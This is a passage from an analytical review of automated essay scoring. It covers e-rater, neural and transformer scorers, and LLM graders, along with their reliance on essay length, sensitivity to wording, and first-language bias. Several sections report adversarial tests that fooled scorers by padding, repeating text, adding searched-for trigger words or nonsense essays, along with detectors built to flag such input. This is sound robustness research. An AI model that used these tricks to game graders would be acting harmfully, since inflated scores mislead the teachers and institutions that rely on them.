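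Averaging is attractive because it makes scores more consistent. ETS studied 5,950 people who had taken the GRE writing test twice, and used scores from different methods on one test to predict the human score on the other. In an earlier study, ETS correlated scores with the grades trained raters gave to candidates' writing from their undergraduate courses.

| Scores used for each essay | Within half a point of the score on the other test | Correlation with undergraduate writing |
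|---|---|---|
| E-rater alone | not reported | 0.24 |
| One human | 72.9% | 0.31 |
| One human, checked by e-rater | 75.5% | not reported |
| One human and e-rater | 77.7% | 0.33 |
| Two humans | 76.6% | 0.38 |

Adding e-rater's score to one human rater's score predicted results on the other test slightly better than adding a second human's score did, but the second human's score improved the prediction of undergraduate writing more. The comparison is rough because the studies used different candidates and probably different versions of e-rater. The difference may arise because some candidates write long essays in every timed test. Rewarding length would then make scores more consistent from one test to the next, but not more relevant to other writing.

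Using e-rater as a check also misses errors that it shares with the human rater, because an essay gets a second reading only when their scores disagree. If a hurried rater and e-rater both give too much credit to a long essay with a "however" in every paragraph, their scores match and the essay isn't read again. The 2013 study found little sign that shell text misled GRE raters in this way. However, the leniency effect it found shows that, even with e-rater as a check, the original scores could be too generous by the standards of the raters who rescored the essays.

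## Neural scorers tested with altered essays

E-rater's designers chose its features and could read the weight of each one. A neural scorer can have millions of weights, none of which stands for a feature that anyone chose. Researchers therefore mostly study neural scorers by altering essays and comparing the scores before and after.

### How a neural scorer picks up length and stock phrases

A neural scorer turns each word of an essay into a list of numbers, then combines the lists into one predicted score through a long series of weighted sums. During training, a program compares each prediction with the human score and squares the difference. If a rater gave an essay a 4 and the scorer predicted 3.2, the squared error is 0.64. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over thousands of essays.

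A neural scorer can reduce its training error by using any feature that predicts the scores. If length correlates 0.7 with the scores, a network that uses only length can have 49% less squared error than one that gives every essay the average score. If "in conclusion" appears mainly in high-scoring essays, adding points for the phrase also reduces the error, whether or not the conclusion follows from the essay. Gao and colleagues note that networks tend to over-rely on features that are easy to extract. Length is much easier to extract than the quality of a reason.

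Many recent scorers are transformers, networks that relate every word in a text to every other and keep track of word positions, so they can work out a text's length without being given a word count. Gao and colleagues trained one, ModernBERT, on transcripts of English learners' speech. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the number of words, compared with 0.66 for the examiners' scores. By the correction for unreliability, random error in the examiners' scores could explain the whole gap only if the reliability of those scores was as low as about 0.57.

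### A simple network that uses length

*Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring* (Jeon and Strube, 2021) tested how far length alone could improve a basic scorer. The scorer was a recurrent network, which processes an essay word by word and produces an output for each word. Such scorers usually add up the outputs and divide by the number of words in the essay. Jeon and Strube instead divided by the average word count of all essays on the same question. If the average is 350 words, the result for a 500-word essay is 500/350, or about 1.43, times as large as before, which gives the network information about length.

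On ASAP, this change raised the average kappa from 0.736 to 0.766, about the same as the best earlier neural scorers (0.764). On TOEFL essays, which had to be sorted into three score levels, accuracy stayed at 64%, below the 66.7% of an earlier neural scorer. Essay length has a correlation of 0.70 with scores in ASAP and 0.59 in the TOEFL essays, which also vary less in length. Jeon and Strube conclude that earlier neural scorers may have owed part of their success on ASAP to length.

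The results for individual questions make this conclusion less certain. About 70% of the total gain came from one question, the 10th-grade narratives scored up to 60, where kappa rose from 0.536 to 0.706. The average gain on the other seven questions was only 0.01. Yet Jeon and Strube report that this narrative question has the weakest correlation between length and score. Its essays are by far the longest, so plain averaging may have worked badly there for some other reason.

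They then added a measure of content. It compares the share of each word in an essay with its share in low-, middle- and high-scoring essays, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over all words of p × log(p / q)

*p* is a word's share of the text in one group of essays, and *q* is its share in the new essay. The divergence is zero if all the shares match. Suppose the essays use only three words, "computer", "research" and "fun". Their shares are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in high-scoring essays, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 in low-scoring ones, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in a new essay. With natural logarithms, the new essay's divergence is 0.05 from the high group and 0.17 from the low group, so its vocabulary is more like that of a high-scoring essay. The network received three divergences, one for each group.

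Jeon and Strube repeated the experiments with XLNet, a transformer that its developers had already trained on a large amount of general text.

| Network | ASAP (kappa) | TOEFL (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, plain average | 0.736 | 64.2% |
| Recurrent, with length | 0.766 | 64.0% |
| Recurrent, with length and content | 0.772 | 66.9% |
| XLNet, plain average | 0.766 | 71.9% |
| XLNet, with length | 0.767 | 71.8% |
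| XLNet, with length and content | 0.786 | 72.8% |

The content measure helped on both sets of essays, while length helped only the recurrent network on ASAP. XLNet may have gained nothing from the extra information because it could already represent length. The networks with the content measure still had access to length, so the results don't show that they relied on length less. The measure may also carry some information about length, because a short essay lacks many of the words in all three groups and so tends to diverge more from each. Like e-rater's vocabulary features, the measure ignores word order.

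### Essays with text added, deleted or shuffled

In *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020) changed up to 25% of each of 2,600 ASAP essays to find out what neural scorers would overlook. They added song lyrics, parts of political speeches, Wikipedia sentences, repeated sentences, true facts or false statements. They also deleted the beginning, the end or random sentences, introduced grammatical errors, replaced words with synonyms, and shuffled the sentences. None of the changes specifically targeted connectives.

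They tested five scoring systems. EASE is a feature-based model that came third among 154 teams in the ASAP competition. The other four were neural:

- LSTM-MoT, a recurrent network from 2016
- SkipFlow, which also tracks how the meaning develops over the essay
- a memory network, which compares an essay with stored examples of each score
- a scorer based on BERT, an early transformer

EASE raised the scores of about 82% of the altered essays, while LSTM-MoT raised only 7%. When the researchers added text, the memory network raised about half of the scores, by around 30% of the score range, while the scores from EASE and SkipFlow changed much less. LSTM-MoT lowered about nine scores in ten, by an average of 27% of the range. EASE raised 83% of scores even when the researchers introduced grammatical errors.

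Length explains part of this. When the researchers added text at the beginning, more essays gained points if the addition made them longer than if they were kept at their original length. Even when the researchers added false statements, EASE and the memory network gave about half of the essays higher scores.

The researchers also submitted nonsense essays from Perelman's BABEL program. On the question about computers, which is scored from 2 to 12, the BERT-based scorer gave them an average of 10.8 and SkipFlow gave them 6.0. The BERT-based scorer did worst even though its developers had used altered essays, with shuffled paragraphs or irrelevant content, to make it more robust.

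For comparison, 200 people scored altered essays. The table gives some of the results.

| Alteration | People who lowered the score | People who raised it | Average drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical errors | 91% | 6% | 40% |
| Song lyrics added | 92% | 3% | 33% |
| Shuffled sentences | 69% | 15% | 24% |
| False statements added | 80% | 11% | 24% |
| Repeated sentences | 72% | 14% | 16% |

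The participants also saw the original essay, which makes an alteration easier to notice, whereas an exam rater sees only one version. Kabra and colleagues conclude that scoring systems barely react to heavy changes. That conclusion fits some of the systems much better than others, since LSTM-MoT's scores fell about as much as people's did.

### Overstable and oversensitive scorers

A scorer is overstable if its score hardly changes when an alteration destroys an essay's meaning, and oversensitive if its score changes greatly when only a few words change. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, found both problems in SkipFlow, in a memory network and in a BERT-based scorer, using about 100 essays for each ASAP question.

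In one example of overstability, the researchers kept 40% of an essay's words and scrambled their order. SkipFlow gave the original 25 out of 30 and the scrambled version 26. The other two scorers also changed their scores by only one point. Shuffling the order of sentences changed scores by 10% for SkipFlow, 2% for the memory network and 3% for the BERT-based scorer. About half of the scores that changed went up.

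In one example of oversensitivity, adding the words "loyalty gratitude friendship" to essays on one question raised every SkipFlow score, by an average of half the score range. To find such words, a program started with "the the the" and repeatedly replaced each word, using the network's weights to estimate which replacement would change the score most. The abstract reports changes in about 95% of essays, but in the detailed results for five questions, adding three words raised between 41% and 100% of the scores, depending on the question and the scorer.

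Many of the effective words were rare in the training essays and occurred mainly at certain scores. On one question, "homesickness" was associated with the top score and the misspelling "conclution" with zero. A network can learn a stock phrase as a shortcut in the same way, giving points for it in any essay because a few strong writers happened to use it.

### Which words produced the score?

Singla and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method that divides an essay's score among its words so that the shares add up to the score. The method moves in small steps from an empty input to the full essay and adds up how much each word changes the score along the way.

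Suppose a word adds one point to an essay's score by itself and two points when a second word is also present, while the second word adds nothing alone. An essay with both words scores 2, and the method credits 1.5 points to the first word and 0.5 to the second. It splits the extra point equally between them, so the credits don't show that this point required both words.

The memory network gave more credit to function words such as "to" and "of" than to topic words such as "libraries". The BERT-based scorer gave most of the credit to markers that delimit the text and to very common words. SkipFlow's most important words were mostly relevant to the question, but in one sample essay it gave no credit to anything after the first 30%.

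The researchers then deleted words, starting with the least important. With a quarter of the words gone, the BERT-based scorer kept at least 95% of its original kappa, and the other two did so even after larger deletions. The researchers concluded that 30–50% of the words determine the score, and that the scorers work like a "bag of words", in which order and context hardly matter.

The attributions also did not support Perelman's view that rare words earn points. Rare words from BABEL essays, such as "legerdemain", counted against the score. This is hard to reconcile with the high scores that the BERT-based scorer in the 2020 tests gave whole BABEL essays, but the two studies used different BERT-based scorers.

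### Defences proposed in 2020 and 2021

As a defence, Kabra and colleagues added altered essays to the scorers' training data, with scores reduced by as much as people had reduced them. This helped only marginally.

Singla and colleagues instead built detectors that would send suspicious essays to a human. The first looked for the unusually high credit that added trigger words receive, about three times that of ordinary words. It was right for 94% of test essays, some of which contained trigger words absent from its training data. The second used a language model to measure how predictable the text was, since scrambled or nonsensical text is much less predictable than normal essays. On the three questions reported, it detected at least 98% of shuffled essays and all the BABEL essays, but only 80–83% of essays with replaced words.

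The second detector also wrongly flagged 0.4% to 0.9% of normal essays, or 400 to 900 in every 100,000. This is a much higher rate than ETS's BABEL detector had among real test essays. A fluent false statement is probably also predictable enough to pass the second detector.

In a small trial with a language-testing company, 3 experts and 20 test-takers tried to fool its scoring system. The detectors caught most nonsense, repetition and trigger words, with an F1 score of 0.89. (F1 combines the share of flagged essays that were flagged correctly with the share of essays needing a flag that got one, and a perfect score is 1.) For bad grammar and repeating part of the question, F1 was only 0.48. Both are common in honest essays, so a detector can't reject every essay that contains them.

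### Later tests of transformer scorers

In *Beyond Agreement*, Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024) criticised both earlier sets of tests for changing several qualities at once; adding song lyrics, for example, affects length, vocabulary and relevance. They tried to change one quality at a time in essays by learners of English, and scored the results with BERT and two related transformers, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The table gives the range of average score changes across the three scorers and two collections of essays, on a scale from 1 to 5.

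| Alteration | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Errors corrected | +0.84 to +1.06 |
| Misspellings added | −0.50 to −0.92 |
| Neighbouring words swapped or moved | −0.54 to −1.26 |
| Sentences shuffled across the essay | −0.01 to −0.10 |

Correcting errors raised these scorers' scores by about a point. Changing the word order clearly lowered scores, which contradicts the idea that BERT-type scorers treat an essay as a bag of words. Wang and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients may miss such effects because the method doesn't show how words interact. But this limitation can't explain why scrambling the words had so little effect in the 2021 tests. Two of the three scorers in those tests were older designs, but the third used BERT.

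In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, ETS researchers Ravindran and Choi (2025) tested a DeBERTa scorer on 10,356 argumentative essays by US students in grades 6 to 12, scored from 1 to 6. The scorer agreed closely with human raters, with a kappa of 0.87.

| Alteration | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Essay repeated once | +0.93 |
| Essay repeated twice | +1.28 |
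| Words scrambled | −2.10 |
| Blocks of text reordered | −0.06 |
| Ten words typical of high-scoring essays added | −0.09 |
| Three impressive but empty sentences added | −0.05 |

Nearly 80% of the essays gained at least a point when repeated once. Essays that human raters had given a 4 gained 1.04 points on average, while those given a 6 gained only 0.27 because they had little room to rise. Repeating an essay doesn't change its error rate, average word length or share of connectives, so the gain must come from the amount of text. The training essays probably included few or no copied texts, so the network couldn't learn to penalize repetition.

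Essays with repeated paragraphs had also received inflated scores from e-rater in 2001, but Walsh and Ivan found that duplication slightly lowered scores in their hybrid system based on language models.

The test with the three empty sentences comes closest to testing transition phrases, since one of the sentences begins with "Consequently". Adding them did not raise scores. However, Ravindran and Choi tried only this one 26-word passage, which was unrelated to any topic, and always put it at the end. Shell text that introduces a candidate's own points might do better.

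The studies agree most about sentence order. Rearranging an essay's sentences or blocks of text barely changes the scores that most transformer scorers give, even if the new order separates a "therefore" from its reason.

### Training a scorer to rely less on a shortcut

Gao and colleagues changed what the training program tries to minimise:

loss = −(correlation with human scores) + λ × (correlation with word count)

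The number λ (lambda) sets how heavily the loss penalises correlation with word count. The original ModernBERT marker correlated 0.76 with human scores and 0.87 with word count, so with λ at 0.13 its loss is −0.76 + 0.13 × 0.87, or −0.647. A hypothetical version that correlated 0.75 with human scores and 0.66 with word count would have a loss of −0.664. Because this is lower, training would favour that version despite its slightly lower accuracy. In the experiments, a λ of about 0.13 reduced the correlation with word count to the examiners' level, and accuracy remained competitive.

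The method works only for shortcuts that someone can name in advance and count, such as the number of words or transition phrases. Gao and colleagues tested it only on spoken English, so the results for essays could differ.

*Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning* (2026) addresses a shortcut that led a neural scorer to underrate some complex writing by people who speak English as a second language. The new training uses pairs of essays of similar quality and teaches the network to represent them in similar ways. In 214 underrated essays that benefited from this training, subordinate clauses were more common than in the average learner's essay. The paper presents this as evidence that the network had stopped penalizing complex sentences. But the sample includes only essays for which the training worked, so it doesn't show how often the training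 failed.

Training on altered essays has also worked better since 2020. In 2025, Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues reported in *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* that this kind of training made gaming strategies significantly less successful against transformer scorers in medical education. Short factual answers may be easier to protect than essays, because a grader can check them for specific content.

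### What altered essays can show about ordinary scoring

Students are unlikely to hand in essays with their sentences in random order. The sentences in the training essays are in the order the writers chose, so a network can ignore the order and still predict those scores well. A network that fails on shuffled essays may still rank ordinary essays well, but its failure suggests that when two students make the same points and one arranges them better, it will give little credit for the arrangement.

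Some alterations are also much more extreme than real writing. Wang and colleagues misspelled 30% of the words in half of the sentences, or about 15% of all words. In the GRE and TOEFL essays that Flor and colleagues studied, an average of 2.74% of words were misspelled. A scorer's response to an essay with 15% of its words misspelled is weak evidence of how many points it deducts for three or four misspellings. Correcting students' actual errors is more realistic, although the language model that made the corrections may also have improved the wording.

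Repeated essays are unrealistic in a different way, because although a student could easily copy a paragraph, Ravindran and Choi acknowledge that simple software can detect this. Their result matters more as a sign that the scorer relies on length, since that reliance could also benefit students who pad their essays without copying. Gao and colleagues' comparison supports this interpretation for a similar network because it used unaltered responses, but it doesn't show how many points padding would earn. To measure that, researchers could add the kind of sentences students write to fill a page, then have trained raters and the machine separately score the original and padded essays.

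## Large language models as graders

A neural scorer is trained on thousands of human-scored essays, so it can learn the raters' preference for long essays. An LLM grader usually gets no scored examples, so it can't learn the preferences of one group of raters in the same way. But it has been trained on a vast amount of other text, in which correct, formal and elaborate wording often accompanies careful thought, so its shortcuts may differ from those of earlier systems.

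### GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on the school essays

Kundu and Barbosa tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Meta's Llama 2. Both gave lower scores on average than the human raters. The raters gave the letters about computers an average of 4.3 out of 6, compared with 3.6 from Llama 2 and 1.9 from ChatGPT. Llama 2 never gave a letter more than 4. On the stories about patience, the raters' totals averaged about 8 points, compared with 2.7 for Llama 2 and 2.1 for ChatGPT.

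Harsh scoring alone doesn't lower a correlation, but the models also ranked the essays differently from the raters. The table gives the correlations of each model's scores. The last column gives partial correlations, which can be calculated because both models' correlations with word count are published.

| Model and task | Rater 1 | Word count | All conjunctions | All transition phrases | Rater 1, controlling for length |
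|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, letters | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Llama 2, letters | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT, stories | 0.18 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Llama 2, stories | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

Llama 2 agreed with the raters much more closely than ChatGPT did, mostly because both Llama 2 and the raters gave longer essays higher scores. On the letters, Llama 2's scores explained 35% of the variance in rater 1's scores, but only 4% of the variance that length left unexplained. On the stories, ChatGPT was the better predictor once length was controlled for.

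The models' scores correlate less with connectives than human scores do. Length is a simpler explanation for this than the one Kundu and Barbosa give, which is that humans are better at judging how ideas follow from one another. On the letters, the correlation with conjunctions is 0.68 times the correlation with word count for both Llama 2 and rater 1. ChatGPT's scores hardly depended on length, so they hardly depended on conjunctions either.

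The models' scores also differed from the raters' in how they correlated with errors. ChatGPT's scores correlated negatively with all six error counts on both tasks, from −0.01 to −0.24, while the raters' correlations were all slightly positive. Llama 2's correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.11.

ChatGPT's written explanations of its scores reflected spelling more clearly than the scores themselves did. Letters whose explanations mentioned "several" or "numerous" misspellings, or used a similar phrase, contained 13.5 misspellings on average, compared with 8.2 for letters whose explanations did not mention spelling. Yet the two groups' average scores were almost the same, at 1.8 and 1.9. For the stories, the corresponding averages were further apart, at 1.4 and 2.3, as one would expect from a rubric that includes conventions.

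### Is a weak link to length a merit?

The low correlation between ChatGPT's scores and essay length does not by itself show that ChatGPT judged the essays on better grounds than the raters did, because random scores would also be uncorrelated with length.

Suppose a model's scores are simply rater 1's scores with a lot of random error added. Then

correlation of model scores with length = (model with rater) × (rater with length)

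For ChatGPT on the letters, the formula gives 0.23 × 0.74, or 0.17, and the actual figure is 0.20. A very noisy copy of the human scores would depend on length about as weakly, so this result isn't evidence that the model resisted a shortcut. On the stories, the formula gives 0.11 and the actual figure is zero, which is slightly better evidence that it did.

A weak link to length is a merit only if the scores reflect quality in some other way. Adding two scored essays to the prompt improved ChatGPT's agreement with the raters. In a sample of 100 letters with equal numbers at each score from 2 to 6, its correlation with rater 1 rose from 0.36 to 0.65, and in a similar sample of 200 stories it rose from 0.28 to 0.50. But one example had a low score and the other a high score, and the high-scoring essay was probably longer, so the examples may also have taught the model to reward length. Llama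 2 received only one example, and its correlation on the letters fell from 0.79 to 0.69.

### Changing one property at a time

An intervention can give stronger evidence of what causes a lower score than a correlation can. When a researcher misspells words in an existing essay, the ideas, length and writer's ability stay the same, so a lower score must be due to the misspellings.

Wang and colleagues used this method on both LLM graders and the fine-tuned BERT-type scorers. The BERT-type scorers had been trained on human-scored essays, but the LLM graders received no scored examples. The table shows each grader's average score change on 1,100 TOEFL essays, on a scale from 1 to 5, and its agreement with human scores.

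| Alteration | Fine-tuned scorers | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3, 8B | Llama 3, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | +0.99 to +1.03 | +0.64 | +0.92 | +0.58 | +0.64 |
| Misspellings added | −0.79 to −0.92 | −0.76 | −0.80 | −0.37 | −0.56 |
| More complex wording | +0.24 to +0.42 | +0.27 | +0.66 | +0.57 | +1.19 |
| Simpler wording | −0.27 to −0.69 | +0.01 | −0.24 | −0.11 | −0.17 |
| Sentences shuffled across the essay | −0.01 to −0.06 | −0.42 | −0.29 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
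| Agreement with raters (kappa) | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

The LLM graders agreed with the raters much less than the fine-tuned scorers did, but the LLMs detected when an essay's sentences were out of order. Wang and colleagues conclude that the LLMs' reasons for a score are closer to the rubric than the fine-tuned scorers' reasons are.

This conclusion is only partly convincing. Essays lost at most 0.42 points on average, on a four-point range, even when all their sentences were out of order. The study mainly checked whether scores moved in the expected direction and did not measure how far human raters would have moved theirs, so it can't show whether a loss of 0.8 points for heavy misspelling is too much or too little.

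The clearest sign of a shortcut is that Llama 3 gave higher scores to essays with more complex wording. GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the essays with rarer words and more elaborate sentences. In one example from a second set of essays, "save up and work hard to get money" became "accumulate sufficient capital". The larger Llama model scored the rewritten essays 1.19 points higher on average. The rewriting started from error-corrected versions, so the corrections may account for some of the gain, but corrections alone raised scores by only 0.64 points.

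Rubrics for English tests reward a broad vocabulary, so a good rater might also have raised some of these scores. The rewriting may also have changed the content. Similarity in meaning to the originals, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.76 for the complex versions and 0.94 for the corrected versions. Any bias of GPT models toward their own prose is unlikely to be the main cause of the higher scores, because the larger Llama model rewarded the rewriting more than GPT-4 did.

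Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 Turbo for written feedback on 200 pairs of original and altered essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12. Three annotators who compared the feedback without reading the essays could detect the alteration in all pairs with more complex wording and in 68% of those with added misspellings, but in only 20% of those with sentences shuffled across the essay. A badly ordered essay would therefore often get much the same comments as a well-ordered one.

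Adding a few scored examples to the prompt raised the larger Llama model's agreement (kappa) from 0.39 to 0.56. Further training on 100 scored essays raised GPT-3.5's kappa from 0.41 to 0.59, and after training on 400 it came close to the BERT-type scorers. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 still responded to the alterations after this training.

### A hybrid scorer for short answers

Walsh and Ivan tested their hybrid scorer on answers to their situational judgment test. In one scenario, two friends disagree about how to run a group project. GPT-5 models detect features of a good answer, such as a way to resolve the conflict, and a regression then combines these into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan built the system from 26,571 answers by 910 students, and it performed comparably to human raters.

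For the experiments, they selected 545 answers by 318 students, covering all 30 questions and the whole range of scores. The average answer had 54 words and a score of 3.11. They altered every answer in several ways and scored it again. The table gives the average score and Cohen's d, which is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

| Alteration | Average words | Average score | Cohen's d |
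|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 | – |
| Answer repeated | 107 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Statement of the skill being tested | 62 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Scenario restated | 96 | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Formulaic sentence added | 66 | 3.28 | 0.16 |

Restating the scenario made the answers 77% longer without changing the average score. Repeating the answer lowered the average score, and Walsh and Ivan suggest that repetition made the answers less clear. In the ETS study by Ravindran and Choi, however, repeating an essay raised a transformer scorer's marks by almost a point.

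The formulaic sentence was "I would approach the situation in a respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner." Walsh and Ivan chose it because students often memorise such phrases for these tests. The sentence raised the average score by 0.17 points and reduced the standard deviation from 1.17 to 1.02, which suggests that weak answers gained more than strong ones. Some credit may be fair because the sentence describes a relevant attitude, but a student could write it without having read the scenario. The experiment tested only one sentence, so it doesn't show how much a student could gain by memorising several.

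To test spelling, a program replaced, deleted or inserted characters at random. Scores barely changed until it had altered about 30% of characters. At that rate, "spelling errors" can become "speloiVg errgprs". The average score fell to 2.80 at 35% and to 1.70 at 50%. Even the lowest rate tested, 5%, would damage about 23% of five-letter words, far more than students misspell in real exams. Ordinary misspellings should therefore have almost no effect on this system's scores.

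Reading level also had little effect on scores. The original answers had an average Flesch–Kincaid grade of 10.5. When a language model rewrote them, the average score was 3.00 at grade 4.7 (d = −0.09) and 3.22 at grade 13.2 (d = 0.10). Over the full range tested, from grade 3.2 to grade 13.2, the average rose by a third of a point. The simplest versions were also the shortest, at 42 words, so they may have lost some content.

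The system did give lower scores to irrelevant answers. When Walsh and Ivan paired each answer with a different question about the same skill, the average score fell to 2.38. When the question was about a different skill, the average fell to 1.69, and 35% of answers got the lowest possible score.

These are good results, but they come from a test of judgement, whose designers did not intend spelling and sentence structure to count. The study also covers only one system, which uses a regression to weight chosen features. A model that assigns the score directly may behave differently. Both researchers work for Acuity Insights, the company that administers the test.

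### Giving the model the surface counts

Hou, Ciuba and Li (2025) added up to ten counts of surface features to an LLM grader's prompt in *Improve LLM-based Automatic Essay Scoring with Linguistic Features*. These included the numbers of words, sentences, characters, nouns and long words. The prompt also stated that essays with higher counts typically get higher scores. Nearly all these counts rise with essay length.

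| Counts in the prompt | Mistral 7B, average kappa on ASAP | GPT-4, average kappa on ASAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.454 | 0.499 |
| One | 0.458 | not tested |
| Three | 0.461 | not tested |
| Ten | 0.492 | 0.488 |

The ten counts helped Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model that anyone can download and run, and slightly lowered GPT-4's average. Mistral gained most on the two tasks that Kundu and Barbosa studied. Its kappa rose from 0.25 to 0.42 on the letters and from 0.39 to 0.51 on the stories, but fell slightly on two of the four tasks based on a reading passage. GPT-4's average is less precise because Hou and colleagues tested it on at most 500 essays per task.

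Hou and colleagues conclude that linguistic features can benefit LLM scoring. Mistral's agreement with the ASAP raters improved, but those raters gave long essays higher scores, and the prompt in effect tells the model to do the same. Padding an essay raises almost every count listed in the prompt. The experiment had no version that gave the counts without the statement linking them to higher scores, so it doesn't show whether the model used the counts or just gave higher scores to essays that looked long.

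Mizumoto and Eguchi found a larger gain in a 2023 study. According to *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, GPT's kappa on TOEFL essays rose from 0.39 to 0.62 when the researchers supplemented its scores with counts of linguistic features.

### Length and the models of 2026

*Close in Order, Off in Scale* tested 18 open-weight models on 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0. The best, GLM-5.2, reached a kappa of 0.604. The models' scores had a median rank correlation of 0.42 with essay length (range 0.24 to 0.51), compared with 0.73 for human scores. The median model scored the shortest fifth of essays 0.52 points higher than the raters, and the longest fifth 0.78 points lower. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* found the same tendency in 11 of 12 tests of smaller models. It notes that this is the opposite of the preference for long answers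 that other researchers have found when large models judge chatbot responses.

The paper on the 18 models suggests that models which give length less weight may be closer to what the rubric describes, but the noisy-copy calculation is again a reason for caution. The median correlation between model and human scores was 0.53, so a noisy copy of the human scores would have a correlation with length of about 0.53 × 0.73 = 0.39, close to the observed 0.42. The models also gave fewer extreme scores, with 97% of essays getting a 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% from the raters. Long essays usually had high human scores, so a model that avoids 5s and 6s will underrate them even if length has no effect on its scoring.

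There is better evidence that these models measure something besides length. Controlling for length reduced the median correlation between model and human scores only from 0.53 to 0.36, and the correlation stayed positive for every model. The corresponding figures for ChatGPT and Llama 2 were between 0.12 and 0.23, although they came from different essays and used a different type of correlation.

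The paper then used 100 human-scored essays to adjust the models' scores to the human scale. In one run, the adjusted score was

−6.91 + 0.57 × (average score from three models) + 1.39 × ln(number of words)

Five cut-points turned the result into a score from 1 to 6. This method reached a kappa of 0.758, similar to the 0.745 between human raters. Length alone, with the same adjustment, reached 0.688, higher than any open-weight model without adjustment.

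The adjustment brings the length shortcut back. Doubling an essay's word count adds 1.39 × ln(2), or 0.96 points, before rounding. A student who added no words would need to raise the three models' average score by 1.7 points to get the same increase. The paper advises against using length as a scoring feature for important decisions.

Four commercial models scored only the first 50 essays. Without adjustment, Claude Fable 5.1 reached a kappa of 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.734. Because the sample is so small, the 95% interval for Fable 5.1's kappa runs from 0.59 to 0.85. If larger samples confirm these results, a school could match the agreement between human graders without adding essay length to the formula.

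Models do not always follow length less than raters do. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* compares Llama 3.1 70B with human scores on three collections:

| Collection | Length and human scores | Length and model scores |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (US pupils) | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS (learners of English) | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE (learners of English) | 0.18 | 0.33 |

On ELLIPSE, the model's scores correlated more strongly with essay length than the raters' scores did. Random error in the model's scores would weaken its correlation, so it can't explain the difference. Random error in the raters' scores could, but only if the reliability of those scores was about 0.3 or less.

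The correlation between scores and essay length varied much less across the collections for the model than for the raters. Similarly, on the seven questions in the ASAP 2.0 sample, human scores correlated with length at between 0.58 and 0.80 and model scores at between 0.33 and 0.52, and a question's human correlation had little relation to its model correlation. The models agreed best with the raters on the questions where the two correlations were closest. An LLM grader may apply much the same preference for length everywhere, while raters' preferences depend on the task and the writers.

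Studies in which quality does not increase with length are more informative than any of these correlations. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, a model whose answers averaged 234 characters scored 0.055 higher than one whose answers averaged 538. The graders checked answers against a list of criteria instead of giving a holistic score.

### Errors, informal wording and first language

Current models can be much stricter than human raters about correctness. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* had Llama 3.1 70B score ELLIPSE essays on six traits from 1 to 5. The model's scores were about a point below the raters' for both grammar and conventions, but only 0.12 below for cohesion. Agreement with the raters was also much higher for cohesion (a kappa of 0.57) than for grammar (0.20). The prompt gave only the names of the traits. When it included full descriptions,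 the model scored cohesion 0.55 points lower than the raters did, and still scored grammar and conventions about a point lower.

A constant deduction is easy to correct by adding a point to every grammar score. It also doesn't show that errors have too much influence on the ranking of essays. The paper suggests that the raters may have made allowances for the writers' age and background, which the prompt did not mention.

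In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote answers to 20 essay questions and made three altered versions of each answer, which were meant to keep the same content. They tried to rule out any penalty for style by telling the models to grade only the content and not to penalise grammar, spelling, informal language or writing style. The table gives the average drop in score on a scale from 1 to 10.

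| Altered version | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and spelling errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

All six losses were statistically significant. The same kinds of change made little difference in mathematics and programming. One informal mathematics answer began "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides". A model can check that step however the student words it, but it can't check in the same way whether a reason in an essay is persuasive.

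Bias may not explain all of the lost marks. Rewriting an argument in slang can make it vaguer, and Jadhav and colleagues assigned one human score per question instead of scoring each version, so they could not check whether readers found the versions equally good. The sample is also small. Still, both models penalised informal wording more than errors, so an error count would miss the larger part of the effect.

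Wording can also affect scores differently for different groups of writers. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) tested an open-weight model on TOEFL essays that human raters had placed in low, medium and high bands. Within every band, the model gave higher scores to speakers of European languages than to speakers of East Asian languages. In the low band, it agreed with the raters on 66% of the East Asian group's essays and 48% of the European group's. It disagreed with the raters on 166 of the European group's low-band essays and placed 164 of them in the medium band.

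The paper offers two explanations. The European speakers' essays may have been somewhat better, since each band covers a range of quality, or the model may have responded to sentence structure and typical errors in ways the rubric doesn't justify. Human scores on a finer scale would help decide between them. E-rater's largest gap, by contrast, came from overrating candidates from mainland China, so replacing one kind of scoring system with another could change which writers benefit.

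### Do the criteria in a rubric work separately?

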